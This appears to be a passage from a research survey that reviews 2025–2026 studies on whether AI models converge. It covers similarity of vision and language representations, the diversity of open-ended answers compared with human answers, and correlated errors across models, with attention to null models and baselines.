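In the experiments with images and captions, stronger models were usually also wider (more numbers in each representation) and deeper (more layers). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that both properties raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

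Width matters most for global measures such as CKA. Suppose two representations consist of independent random numbers, with d numbers for each of n items. When d is large compared with n, any two items in a representation are nearly unrelated, while each item is perfectly similar to itself. Both tables of similarities then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they match closely even though neither representation contains any information about the other. Gröger and colleagues proved that the chance level of CKA is of order d/n. For independent, normally distributed numbers, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that gives 0.5 for representations with 1,024 numbers per item and 0.8 for those with 4,096. Real representations usually vary along fewer independent directions than random ones, which lowers the chance level but does not remove it.

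The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for models of any width, which is 0.0098 when k = 10 and n = 1,024. A researcher can also keep k the same throughout a study, whereas each model's width is set by its architecture.

Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of many chance scores tends to exceed a typical one, just as the highest of a hundred dice rolls is usually a six. Gröger and colleagues showed that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

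μ + Cσ√(log M)

where M is the number of layer pairs, μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The growth is slow. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 increases the second term by about a quarter. But stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects combine and can produce a trend with capability by themselves.

Their remedy is to calculate what the same analysis would find after destroying any real relationship:

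1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, applying the same shuffle to every layer of the language model.
3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search, and record the new best score.
4. Do this many times, then combine the shuffled scores with the real one and find a threshold, τ, that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
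5. Convert the real score, s, into a calibrated one:

calibrated score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

With a threshold of 0.5, a CKA score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.45 becomes 0. A perfect score stays at 1. Repeating the search in the third step is essential because, as Gröger and colleagues found, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models an advantage.

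They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same procedure and kind of data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one representation fits onto another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

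Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common global structure, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also found that when models gave an item the same neighbours, the distances to those neighbours did not match. A test with video models gave similar results when the models were large enough. They write that the global trend "largely disappears", though correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are not zero.

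The shuffling test is easy to pass because it only tests whether two models have any relationship at all. Two models that both separate animals from vehicles will pass. A pass does not show whether the task, the data or the architecture produced the relationship. Comparisons with untrained networks and with models trained on separate data address that question more directly. Shuffling also assumes that items are interchangeable. If a collection contains clusters, such as many photographs of the same place, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that preserves them.

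### Which items are related and how far apart they are

The contrast that Gröger and colleagues drew changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on how strong each relationship is. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these differences with a two-by-two design:

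| | Which items are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours at similar distances |
| Global | Shared links in the shortest connecting network | Shared links of similar length |

The shortest connecting network, or minimum spanning tree, joins all the items with the smallest total link length. A network of n items has n − 1 links, and the global score is the fraction of those links that two models share. In the six-item example, X's network runs dog–puppy–wolf–car–van–bicycle and Y's runs wolf–dog–puppy–bicycle–car–van. They share the links dog–puppy and car–van, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

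To add distances, You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

D_X and D_Y are the distances between the two items in each model, adjusted for the overall scale of each representation, and t sets the measure's tolerance for disagreement. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is about 0.91 when t = 1, 0.39 when t = 0.1, and almost 0 when t = 0.01.

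You and colleagues compared 204 pairs of models using the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They calibrated all four measures by shuffling. All 204 pairs exceeded chance on both measures of which items are related, and both scores generally rose with model size. Requiring similar distances lowered local and global scores by similar amounts, as this table of the remaining percentages shows.

| Tolerance t | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
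|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, because a smaller t penalises the same mismatch more. The rise with capability also flattened as t fell, which is more informative. You and colleagues concluded that relations converge at both scales while distances converge much more weakly, so the important division is between relations and distances, not between local and global. Video and text models showed the same pattern.

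Distances that agree only "weakly" can still be related. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, a remaining score of 85.6% at t = 1 would mean the distances differed by about 17%. But part of this agreement may be uninformative, because wide representations often place most items at similar distances from one another.

The global measure also captures a lot of local structure. The link between an item and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest connecting network, and such links make up at least half of it. In model X they are four of the five links, and only wolf–car crosses between the groups. The correlation of 0.968 between the local and global scores across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising. You and colleagues have shown that convergence extends to one kind of global structure, and they acknowledge that other kinds may behave differently. A measure that counted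 only long-range links would be a harder test.

### Larger collections of images and captions

All the cross-modal scores so far came from small collections of items. In a collection of 1,024, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may be only loosely related to it. Two models can then share neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more images and captions to the collection while still looking up neighbours only for the original 1,024.

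For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. On average, the models shared between one and two of each item's ten neighbours in the small collection, and about one neighbour for every 12 items in the large one. At k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The remaining matches among a million items or more were mostly near-duplicates that Koepke and colleagues had failed to remove.

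In a large collection, the nearest neighbours in an image model and a language model can differ even when both are sensible matches. In the image model, a photograph of a car may be closest to one of another car in the same pose, while in the language model its caption may be closest to a caption about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the score fell because the larger collections made the test too hard for any two models. They compared language models with each other and vision models with each other in the same large collections, and these scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. A lower chance level can't explain the fall either, since chance was only about 0.01 even in the small collection. The score of 0.008 is still far above the chance level for 15 million items, which is less than one in a million. So some relationship remains, but identical representations would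 share neighbours at every scale.

When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Among 15 million items, however, the nearest 1% is 150,000 neighbours, which is a broad category. In a collection of a million, the trend with language-model strength also disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k covered the nearest 1%.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer models. They ran the 1,024-item test on 55 language models, fitted a line to the older models' scores, and used it to predict the scores of newer models that had surpassed the strongest model in the original study on at least one benchmark. When they measured strength by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means the line predicted worse than the newer models' average would have. The newer models'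 similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off while their test results kept improving. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by common-sense completion or by prediction of Wikipedia text, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

This levelling-off has at least two possible explanations. Language models may have reached the limit of what they have in common with vision models, or DINOv2 and the short captions may limit the score, so that it would not rise even if the language models improved further. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern with larger versions of DINOv2, but left the effect of improving both sides together to later work.

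A separate experiment on captions used labelled photographs from ImageNet and generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions made image and text models more alike, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. One measure was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. The RSA score between image and text models was only 51–58% of the score between image models. On CKA, which depends heavily on a few broad directions of variation, the equivalent figure was 83–92%.

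Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on coarse categories but organise the details differently. However, they also found that within single ImageNet categories, RSA between image and text models reached 77–85% of the level that vision models reached with one another. That shortfall is smaller than the one for the ranking as a whole, so the models also share some structure within categories. The evidence against a match is strongest for an item's closest neighbours.

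They also relaxed the one-to-one pairing of images and captions, using several captions for each image or several images for each caption. The scores fell, even though they counted any correct partner as a match. They treat this as a fault in the measure, which cannot separate real disagreement from differences in how many items each side has.

### What the three results jointly allow

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use the word "local" differently. Gröger and colleagues used it for an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, a scale that Koepke and colleagues would call coarse. Where the studies overlap, they agree that image and text models tend to place the same items among the 1% nearest to a given item. Within the range of models that Huh and colleagues studied, this tendency grew with capability.

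You et al. measured their global result on the same 1,024 items, so it has the same limit. Nobody has reported how much the shortest connecting networks overlap in a collection of millions. The overlap would probably fall sharply, because at least half of each network consists of links between nearest neighbours, and the overlap of nearest neighbours at k = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

The CKA results look harder to reconcile. Gröger and colleagues found little convergence by this measure, while Koepke and colleagues found agreement between image and text models close to that between vision models. But the second result concerns similarity at one moment, not convergence. The ImageNet descriptions were also much longer than the Wikipedia captions.

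Present evidence therefore suggests that image and text models share broad groupings of everyday things, but the exact distances between those things match much less, and in large collections the closest neighbours rarely match. This is enough to reject the view that each network develops an arrangement of its own, but it does not establish the single end point that Huh and colleagues proposed. The levelling-off in newer models is mild evidence against a steady approach to one.

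Jha and colleagues' translations and Koepke and colleagues' comparisons both show detailed agreement between models of the same kind, but these are also the models most likely to share data and training methods. This means that c, the probability from the earlier calculation that a common cause alone would make the models alike, is highest where the resemblance is greatest. Image and text models offer a cleaner comparison because their inputs differ, but their resemblance is coarse. Any useful system that handles photographs or captions probably has to separate animals from vehicles, whether or not AI development has an end point. The likelihood ratio from coarse agreement should therefore be close to 1, though the increase in agreement with capability deserves somewhat more weight.

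Most of these studies compared finished models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead followed networks during training. The networks learned to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, such as mazes and an object-pushing task. They all had the same architecture but received images through different, fixed vision models. Their nearest-neighbour scores with a reference network generally rose during the first ten rounds of training when the vision model was a transformer, but stayed low when it was ResNet, a convolutional network.

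Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, which would mean that a shared prediction task is not enough to produce convergence. But the ResNet model was also much worse at planning, with a success rate of 26% on the pushing task, compared with at least 68% for the others. Its low similarity could therefore reflect low capability, as the training version would predict. Testing a convolutional model that planned as well as the transformers would distinguish between the two explanations.

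All these tests are also limited to items that researchers choose in advance, mostly photographs, captions and passages about things people already have words for. Two models could arrange all of these items identically and still differ on inputs that only one of them had learned to tell apart. This matters for the open-ended framing because the tests can show that models converge on familiar distinctions, but not whether they are also developing new ones.

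## Measuring whether models give alike answers to open questions

Two networks can represent the same inputs similarly and still give different answers, because a request may have many acceptable ones. Researchers therefore also compare what models write in response to open questions, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto. When two models agree on a question with one right answer, the reason may be that both are accurate, and measuring such agreement needs its own null models. Accuracy cannot explain why models give the same answer when hundreds would be acceptable.

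### From prompts to similarity scores

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that have many good answers.
2. Give each prompt to each model many times. The answers vary because a model picks each fragment of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely fragments.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a single representation, or vector.
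4. Calculate the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors, which is close to 0 when the answers have nothing in common and at most 1.

Similarity between answers from different models bears directly on convergence, whereas similarity between answers from the same model shows only how much that model repeats itself. Similarity scores for both also depend on topic, wording and format, so two answers can score highly without containing the same idea.

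### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to more than 70 language models and described 25 of them in detail. The study took 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from about 0.71 to 0.82.

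Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page, although both come from the same developer.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a method for choosing text fragments that is meant to keep answers coherent at high temperatures. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

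The last measure took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers were entirely distinct from the others', and about 22 if nothing in an answer indicated which model wrote it. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 writers with a normal amount of variety, so it is hard to say whether eight is high.

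### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers of all 25 models seemed to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked each model for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics, which produced 9,000 answers. They also examined 2,150 of the original answers about time, from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. They used a language model to record what each answer about time compared time to.

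| Time compared to | New answers (15 models) | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common image | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Both sets of answers have one dominant image and a long list of rare ones, rather than two main clusters. The plot was misleading because its two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation among the new answers, depending on the topic and the embedding model. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to the full vectors, they found more than two clusters, but the number varied widely by method. For the original answers, one method found 42 or 44 clusters, while the other two found five and four.

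A more useful summary is the effective number of metaphors,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the i-th metaphor. Ten equally common metaphors would give 10. The new answers gave 6.23, but 132 of the 750 were lists of several metaphors. Among the answers that settled on one metaphor, the figure was only 1.86, so they were less varied than an even split between two images.

The reanalysis therefore corrects the original study's description of the pattern but confirms that the answers were concentrated. It also shows that time was a favourable example, since models repeated themselves more on it than on the other 11 topics. Rivers are one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that often uses them may be reflecting ordinary human writing.

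### The similarity of answers with different ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues' wider criticism concerns the null model. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher, because they share a topic and usually a format.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in the original data in two ways:

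| How they separated ideas | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of vectors, 50 prompts | 0.72 | 32% |
| A language model's labels, 15 prompts | 0.70 | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But the 61.2% in the min-p experiment is still 1.9 times the first figure in the last column and 3.1 times the second.

This excess is stronger evidence of repetition within a model than of agreement between models. The 61.2% comes from pairs written by the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs came from the pooled answers of many models. The averages between models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the lowest is roughly the same as for answers with different ideas. The stricter comparison also leaves out every pair that shares an idea. People in a group would sometimes repeat one another's ideas, so their answers would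 probably exceed this baseline too.

Only human answers to the same prompts can show how much repetition is normal. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small online pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their wording but kept their main claim, that different models produce strikingly similar outputs. The caption of the time plot now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still mentions two primary visual clusters. They now describe the comparison with unrelated prompts as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. They first concluded that more general solutions were needed in training, but now call methods applied when a model is used "an important part of the solution", alongside changes to training.

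### Comparing models with people

Several other studies do include human answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. The scores below are average distances (1 minus cosine similarity) between the answers of different people or different models, so a higher score means more variety.

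| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's. Wenger and Kenett found the lack of variety only when they compared the answers with one another. Part of the difference came from the form of the answers. When they counted only one-word uses for objects, models scored 0.708 and people scored 0.850, a gap about half the size of the original.

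*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which covers 13 languages. It uses 390 prompts from a public collection, each with about three answers written by volunteers, and 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 models with public weights. Average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people.

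Comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from several people makes the gap look large, at 0.200. This comparison is relevant to readers who all consult the same chatbot, but it favours people because no one person was asked the same question 50 times. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and reduces the gap to 0.093. Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, while people's answers were more alike in Basque.

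Length could distort these scores, since the models' answers averaged about four times as many characters as the human ones. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and recalculated the gap for single models using a different embedding model and a measure of shared character sequences. The gap hardly changed on either measure. They did not repeat the check for the comparison between different models, which is the fairer one.

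Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether models could match human variety by imitating individual people. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, then had three models write as each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI.

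Dong and Yakura then had the models write in the participants' native languages and translate the results into English, which narrowed the gap without closing it. Raising the temperature also narrowed the gap up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature went beyond that point, and about one in seven of its words at that setting was gibberish.

They found that people who received metaphor ideas from an AI system wrote more similar metaphors than people working alone. If some participants in other studies secretly used chatbots, the human baselines in those studies probably understate how varied people are. Wenger and Kenett checked for this by comparing their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety.

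People are not more varied than models on every measure. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used the most varied and evenly spread vocabulary when completing sentences, but Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature beat them at word association. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found more varied vocabulary in texts by four GPT models than in texts by 240 people. However, it measured vocabulary within each text, and essays that each have a varied vocabulary could still all make the same argument.

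### Whether similarity grows with capability

All these comparisons measure similarity at one moment, not convergence. The multilingual study offers one indication that similarity might grow with capability. Davey and colleagues measured how well each model handled a language by how well it translated into that language from English. Better translation went with a larger homogeneity gap in all three embedding models they tried. When the translation score was one standard deviation higher, the gap was 0.036 to 0.039 larger, compared with an average gap of 0.200 on their main measure. The amount of Wikipedia text in a language, its variety of word forms and the number of fragments needed to encode it did not reliably predict the gap.

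Incoherent answers could produce this pattern, because weak models sometimes wrote nonsense in languages they handled badly, and nonsense makes answers less alike. The relationship remained when Davey and colleagues removed cases in which a model often wrote in the wrong language. But the gap they were predicting measures how much a single model repeats itself. Two models could each become more repetitive while settling on different answers, so this result is not yet evidence of convergence between models.

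Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested convergence more directly by comparing models from different providers over time. They gave two sets of prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared each model only with others released at about the same time. On the test of unusual uses for objects, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each using a different set of models to represent the providers.

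The steeper decline may be partly due to length. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector and did not control for list length. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, a prompt that produced wordier uses reduced the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.427. An effect of that size could explain part of a fall of 0.10, but probably not all.

Release date is also only a rough stand-in for capability. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot account for shared training data or for developers training models on other models' outputs. Both could have become more common over the same three years. The trend is therefore evidence that models' answers have become more alike, but it provides little evidence about whether the task caused this.

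### Testing whether variety is absent or suppressed

A model that always gives the same answer may have no others, or may have others it rarely gives by default. Changing the prompt can help show which is true.

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) distinguish accessible diversity, the variety that appears under ordinary prompting, from latent diversity, the variety that a determined questioner can extract. To measure latent diversity, they repeatedly asked for a new answer while listing all earlier answers as forbidden. Their prompts included requests to write about a well-known member of a profession and to prove mathematical theorems.

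Ordinary prompting produced little variety. Across ten requests to write about a member of a profession, each model gave an average of between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

Kirsten and colleagues got more names by asking for them, which means much of the missing variety was suppressed. With the same total of ten answers per prompt, asking for alternatives one after another added a median of more than 80 valid names across the set of prompts, and asking for several answers at once added 51. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was 1% of latent diversity.

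The models may also not know some of the valid names. In 22% of the rounds with a list of forbidden answers, the model failed to give a new valid name, usually because it repeated a forbidden one. Some models also gave many invalid names, up to 71% for Qwen 2.5. Counting distinct answers without checking their validity would have exaggerated what the models knew.

Asking models in general terms to be creative has less effect than asking for specific alternatives. Wenger and Kenett told models that they were about to take a creativity test and offered them $200 for the highest score. On the test of unusual uses, this raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. Asking for bland and unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492. Part of the effect may therefore come from departing from the models' usual instructions, whatever the new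 instructions are.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for metaphors, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers' vectors more varied on average. With the two most effective wordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to just under 4, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers that the language model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the count of ideas less reliable. The new wordings changed how models expressed themselves, but they may not have produced many new ideas.

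### Why default answers barely separate the framings

Prompts can recover some of the missing variety, so the similarity of default answers mostly shows which answers models tend to give, and is much weaker evidence about which answers they can give.

The optimisation framing easily explains this favouritism. Suppose a grader gives the river metaphor an average score of 8.1 and the thief metaphor 8.0. A model trained only to maximise its score should answer "river" every time, because any other choice lowers the average. If another company's grader also scores "river" slightly higher, that company's model should give the same answer. A tiny difference in reward can therefore produce complete agreement, so strong agreement between models does not show that the task strongly favours one answer.

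Training stops well short of producing a perfect maximiser, and the models' other data also matter. Preference tuning is a plausible cause of similar answers, since *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models wrote more varied replies than instruction-tuned models.

The human ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* suggest that the slight preference often belongs to the grader rather than the people making the request. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and these raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Automated graders matched the average human ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations usually weaken when the scores being compared are close together. But if people regard many answers as about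 equally good, a grader that ranks them anyway can push models towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the request. This is evidence for the training version of the optimisation framing only if the task is to please that kind of grader.

Someone who accepts Lehman and Stanley's case against fixed objectives should also expect models trained on a fixed reward to give narrow answers, but may still expect a different kind of process to keep producing new ones. Homogeneous default answers are therefore likely under both framings, so observing them does little to favor either one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

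Models' answers would be more informative once the obvious ones are used up. Researchers could ask models from different developers for a hundred valid answers each and compare the lists. Similar lists would suggest that the models share the same limited range, whereas different lists would mean that only their first choices had converged. Kirsten and colleagues' results give some support to the second possibility, because different models favoured different valid answers. However, all their models together named only 2–24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists for each profession.

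## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Questions with one right answer allow a sharper test than open questions if researchers look at the errors, because such a question usually has many possible wrong answers. When two models both name Canberra as the capital of Australia, they agree because that is the right answer. If both name Sydney, they must agree for some other reason, perhaps because that mistake is common in their training text.

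Error correlation is high when two models fail the same questions. A separate measure, agreement on errors, is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail a question.

### Agreement expected from accuracy

The simplest null model assumes that each model succeeds on its own random selection of the questions. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong should be

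p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of questions. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Matching results on 82% of questions would therefore be striking only for the weaker pair.

A standard correction, called error consistency, divides the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

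(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The accurate pair would score 0.5 if their results matched on 91% of questions, and the weaker pair would score 0.5 at 75%.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed CAPA, which counts only identical answers. With m options per question, the second term of the expected agreement becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1), because two models that choose wrong options at random pick the same one with probability 1/(m − 1). CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Two models that split their probability 49–51 and 51–49 would choose different answers, but CAPA treats them as nearly identical.

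### Surveys of wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on errors using models' answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by choosing at random. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Such close agreement is hard to explain unless the two models have an undisclosed common source.

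More accurate models made the same mistakes more often. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same change adds only about 5 percentage points, less than the 7.6 points added by sharing an architecture.

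This rise may occur partly because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are more likely to contain a trap or a mistake in the answer key.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two collections of multiple-choice questions, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. However, both studies drew on Hugging Face's leaderboard, so they do not confirm the trend independently.

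The random baseline in the table is also too low, because some wrong options draw more answers than others. Suppose one of three wrong options gets 70% of all wrong answers and the others get 15% each. Two independent models that both answer wrongly would then pick the same option about 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). That is much closer to the 60% on HELM than the 33% baseline is.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for some wrong options being more tempting than others. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how strongly each wrong option attracts models. Shared errors still exceeded the baseline from these estimates by an average of about 14% of the largest possible excess. The baseline does not allow for some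 questions being harder than others, which could account for part of the excess.

Tieman and Markou also found that, with accuracy held constant, pairs of models that gave more similar answers to open questions did not clearly share more mistakes. Similarity in open answers and shared mistakes are therefore partly separate, so a study of one cannot replace a study of the other.

Using models as graders can hide shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Goel and colleagues found that graders favoured models with mistakes like their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being graded.

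### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions avoid the usual errors in answer keys because events determine the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

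The models may have learned the outcomes of some questions in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation barely changed, going from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which come from earlier research on different questions. The definition of error also matters, because subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts makes the errors correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the forecast adds 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86.

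Individual people's forecasts on the same questions would be a better baseline for these models than either 0.86 or zero. The 0.86 figure is not the right baseline because real forecasts contain information about the outcome.

The direction of the errors is easier to interpret. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. This is a shared bias, but three models is a small sample, and similar training text or preference tuning could have caused it.

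### How many independent models a group is worth

Three models with Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models by the earlier formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which gives 3/2.54.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a simulated prediction market, in which agents buy shares in the answer they believe and the price combines their views. The agents were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions, rather than forecasting events. Their errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. Increasing the number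 of copies from 5 to 40 did not help, as the formula predicts.

Errors shared by copies of one model are not evidence of convergence, but they are a useful reference point for comparing different models. The table compares error correlations between copies or related models with those between less closely related models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026), which is included in the table, compared 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

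| Study | Test | More closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 (same model) | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough estimates | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Vision and language | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 |
| Chen | Mixed subjects | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 (same family) | 0.38 |

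In the last three rows, the correlation is only 0.02 to 0.14 lower when the models come from different families, so having the same developer explains little of it. The rest could come from web text that all developers use or from the questions themselves.

Chen also showed that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Model A fails when the first lands heads, model B fails when the second lands heads, and model C fails when the two coins differ. The failures of any two models are uncorrelated, and the three never all fail together. If C instead fails when the coins match, the failures of any two models are still uncorrelated, but all three fail together a quarter of the time.

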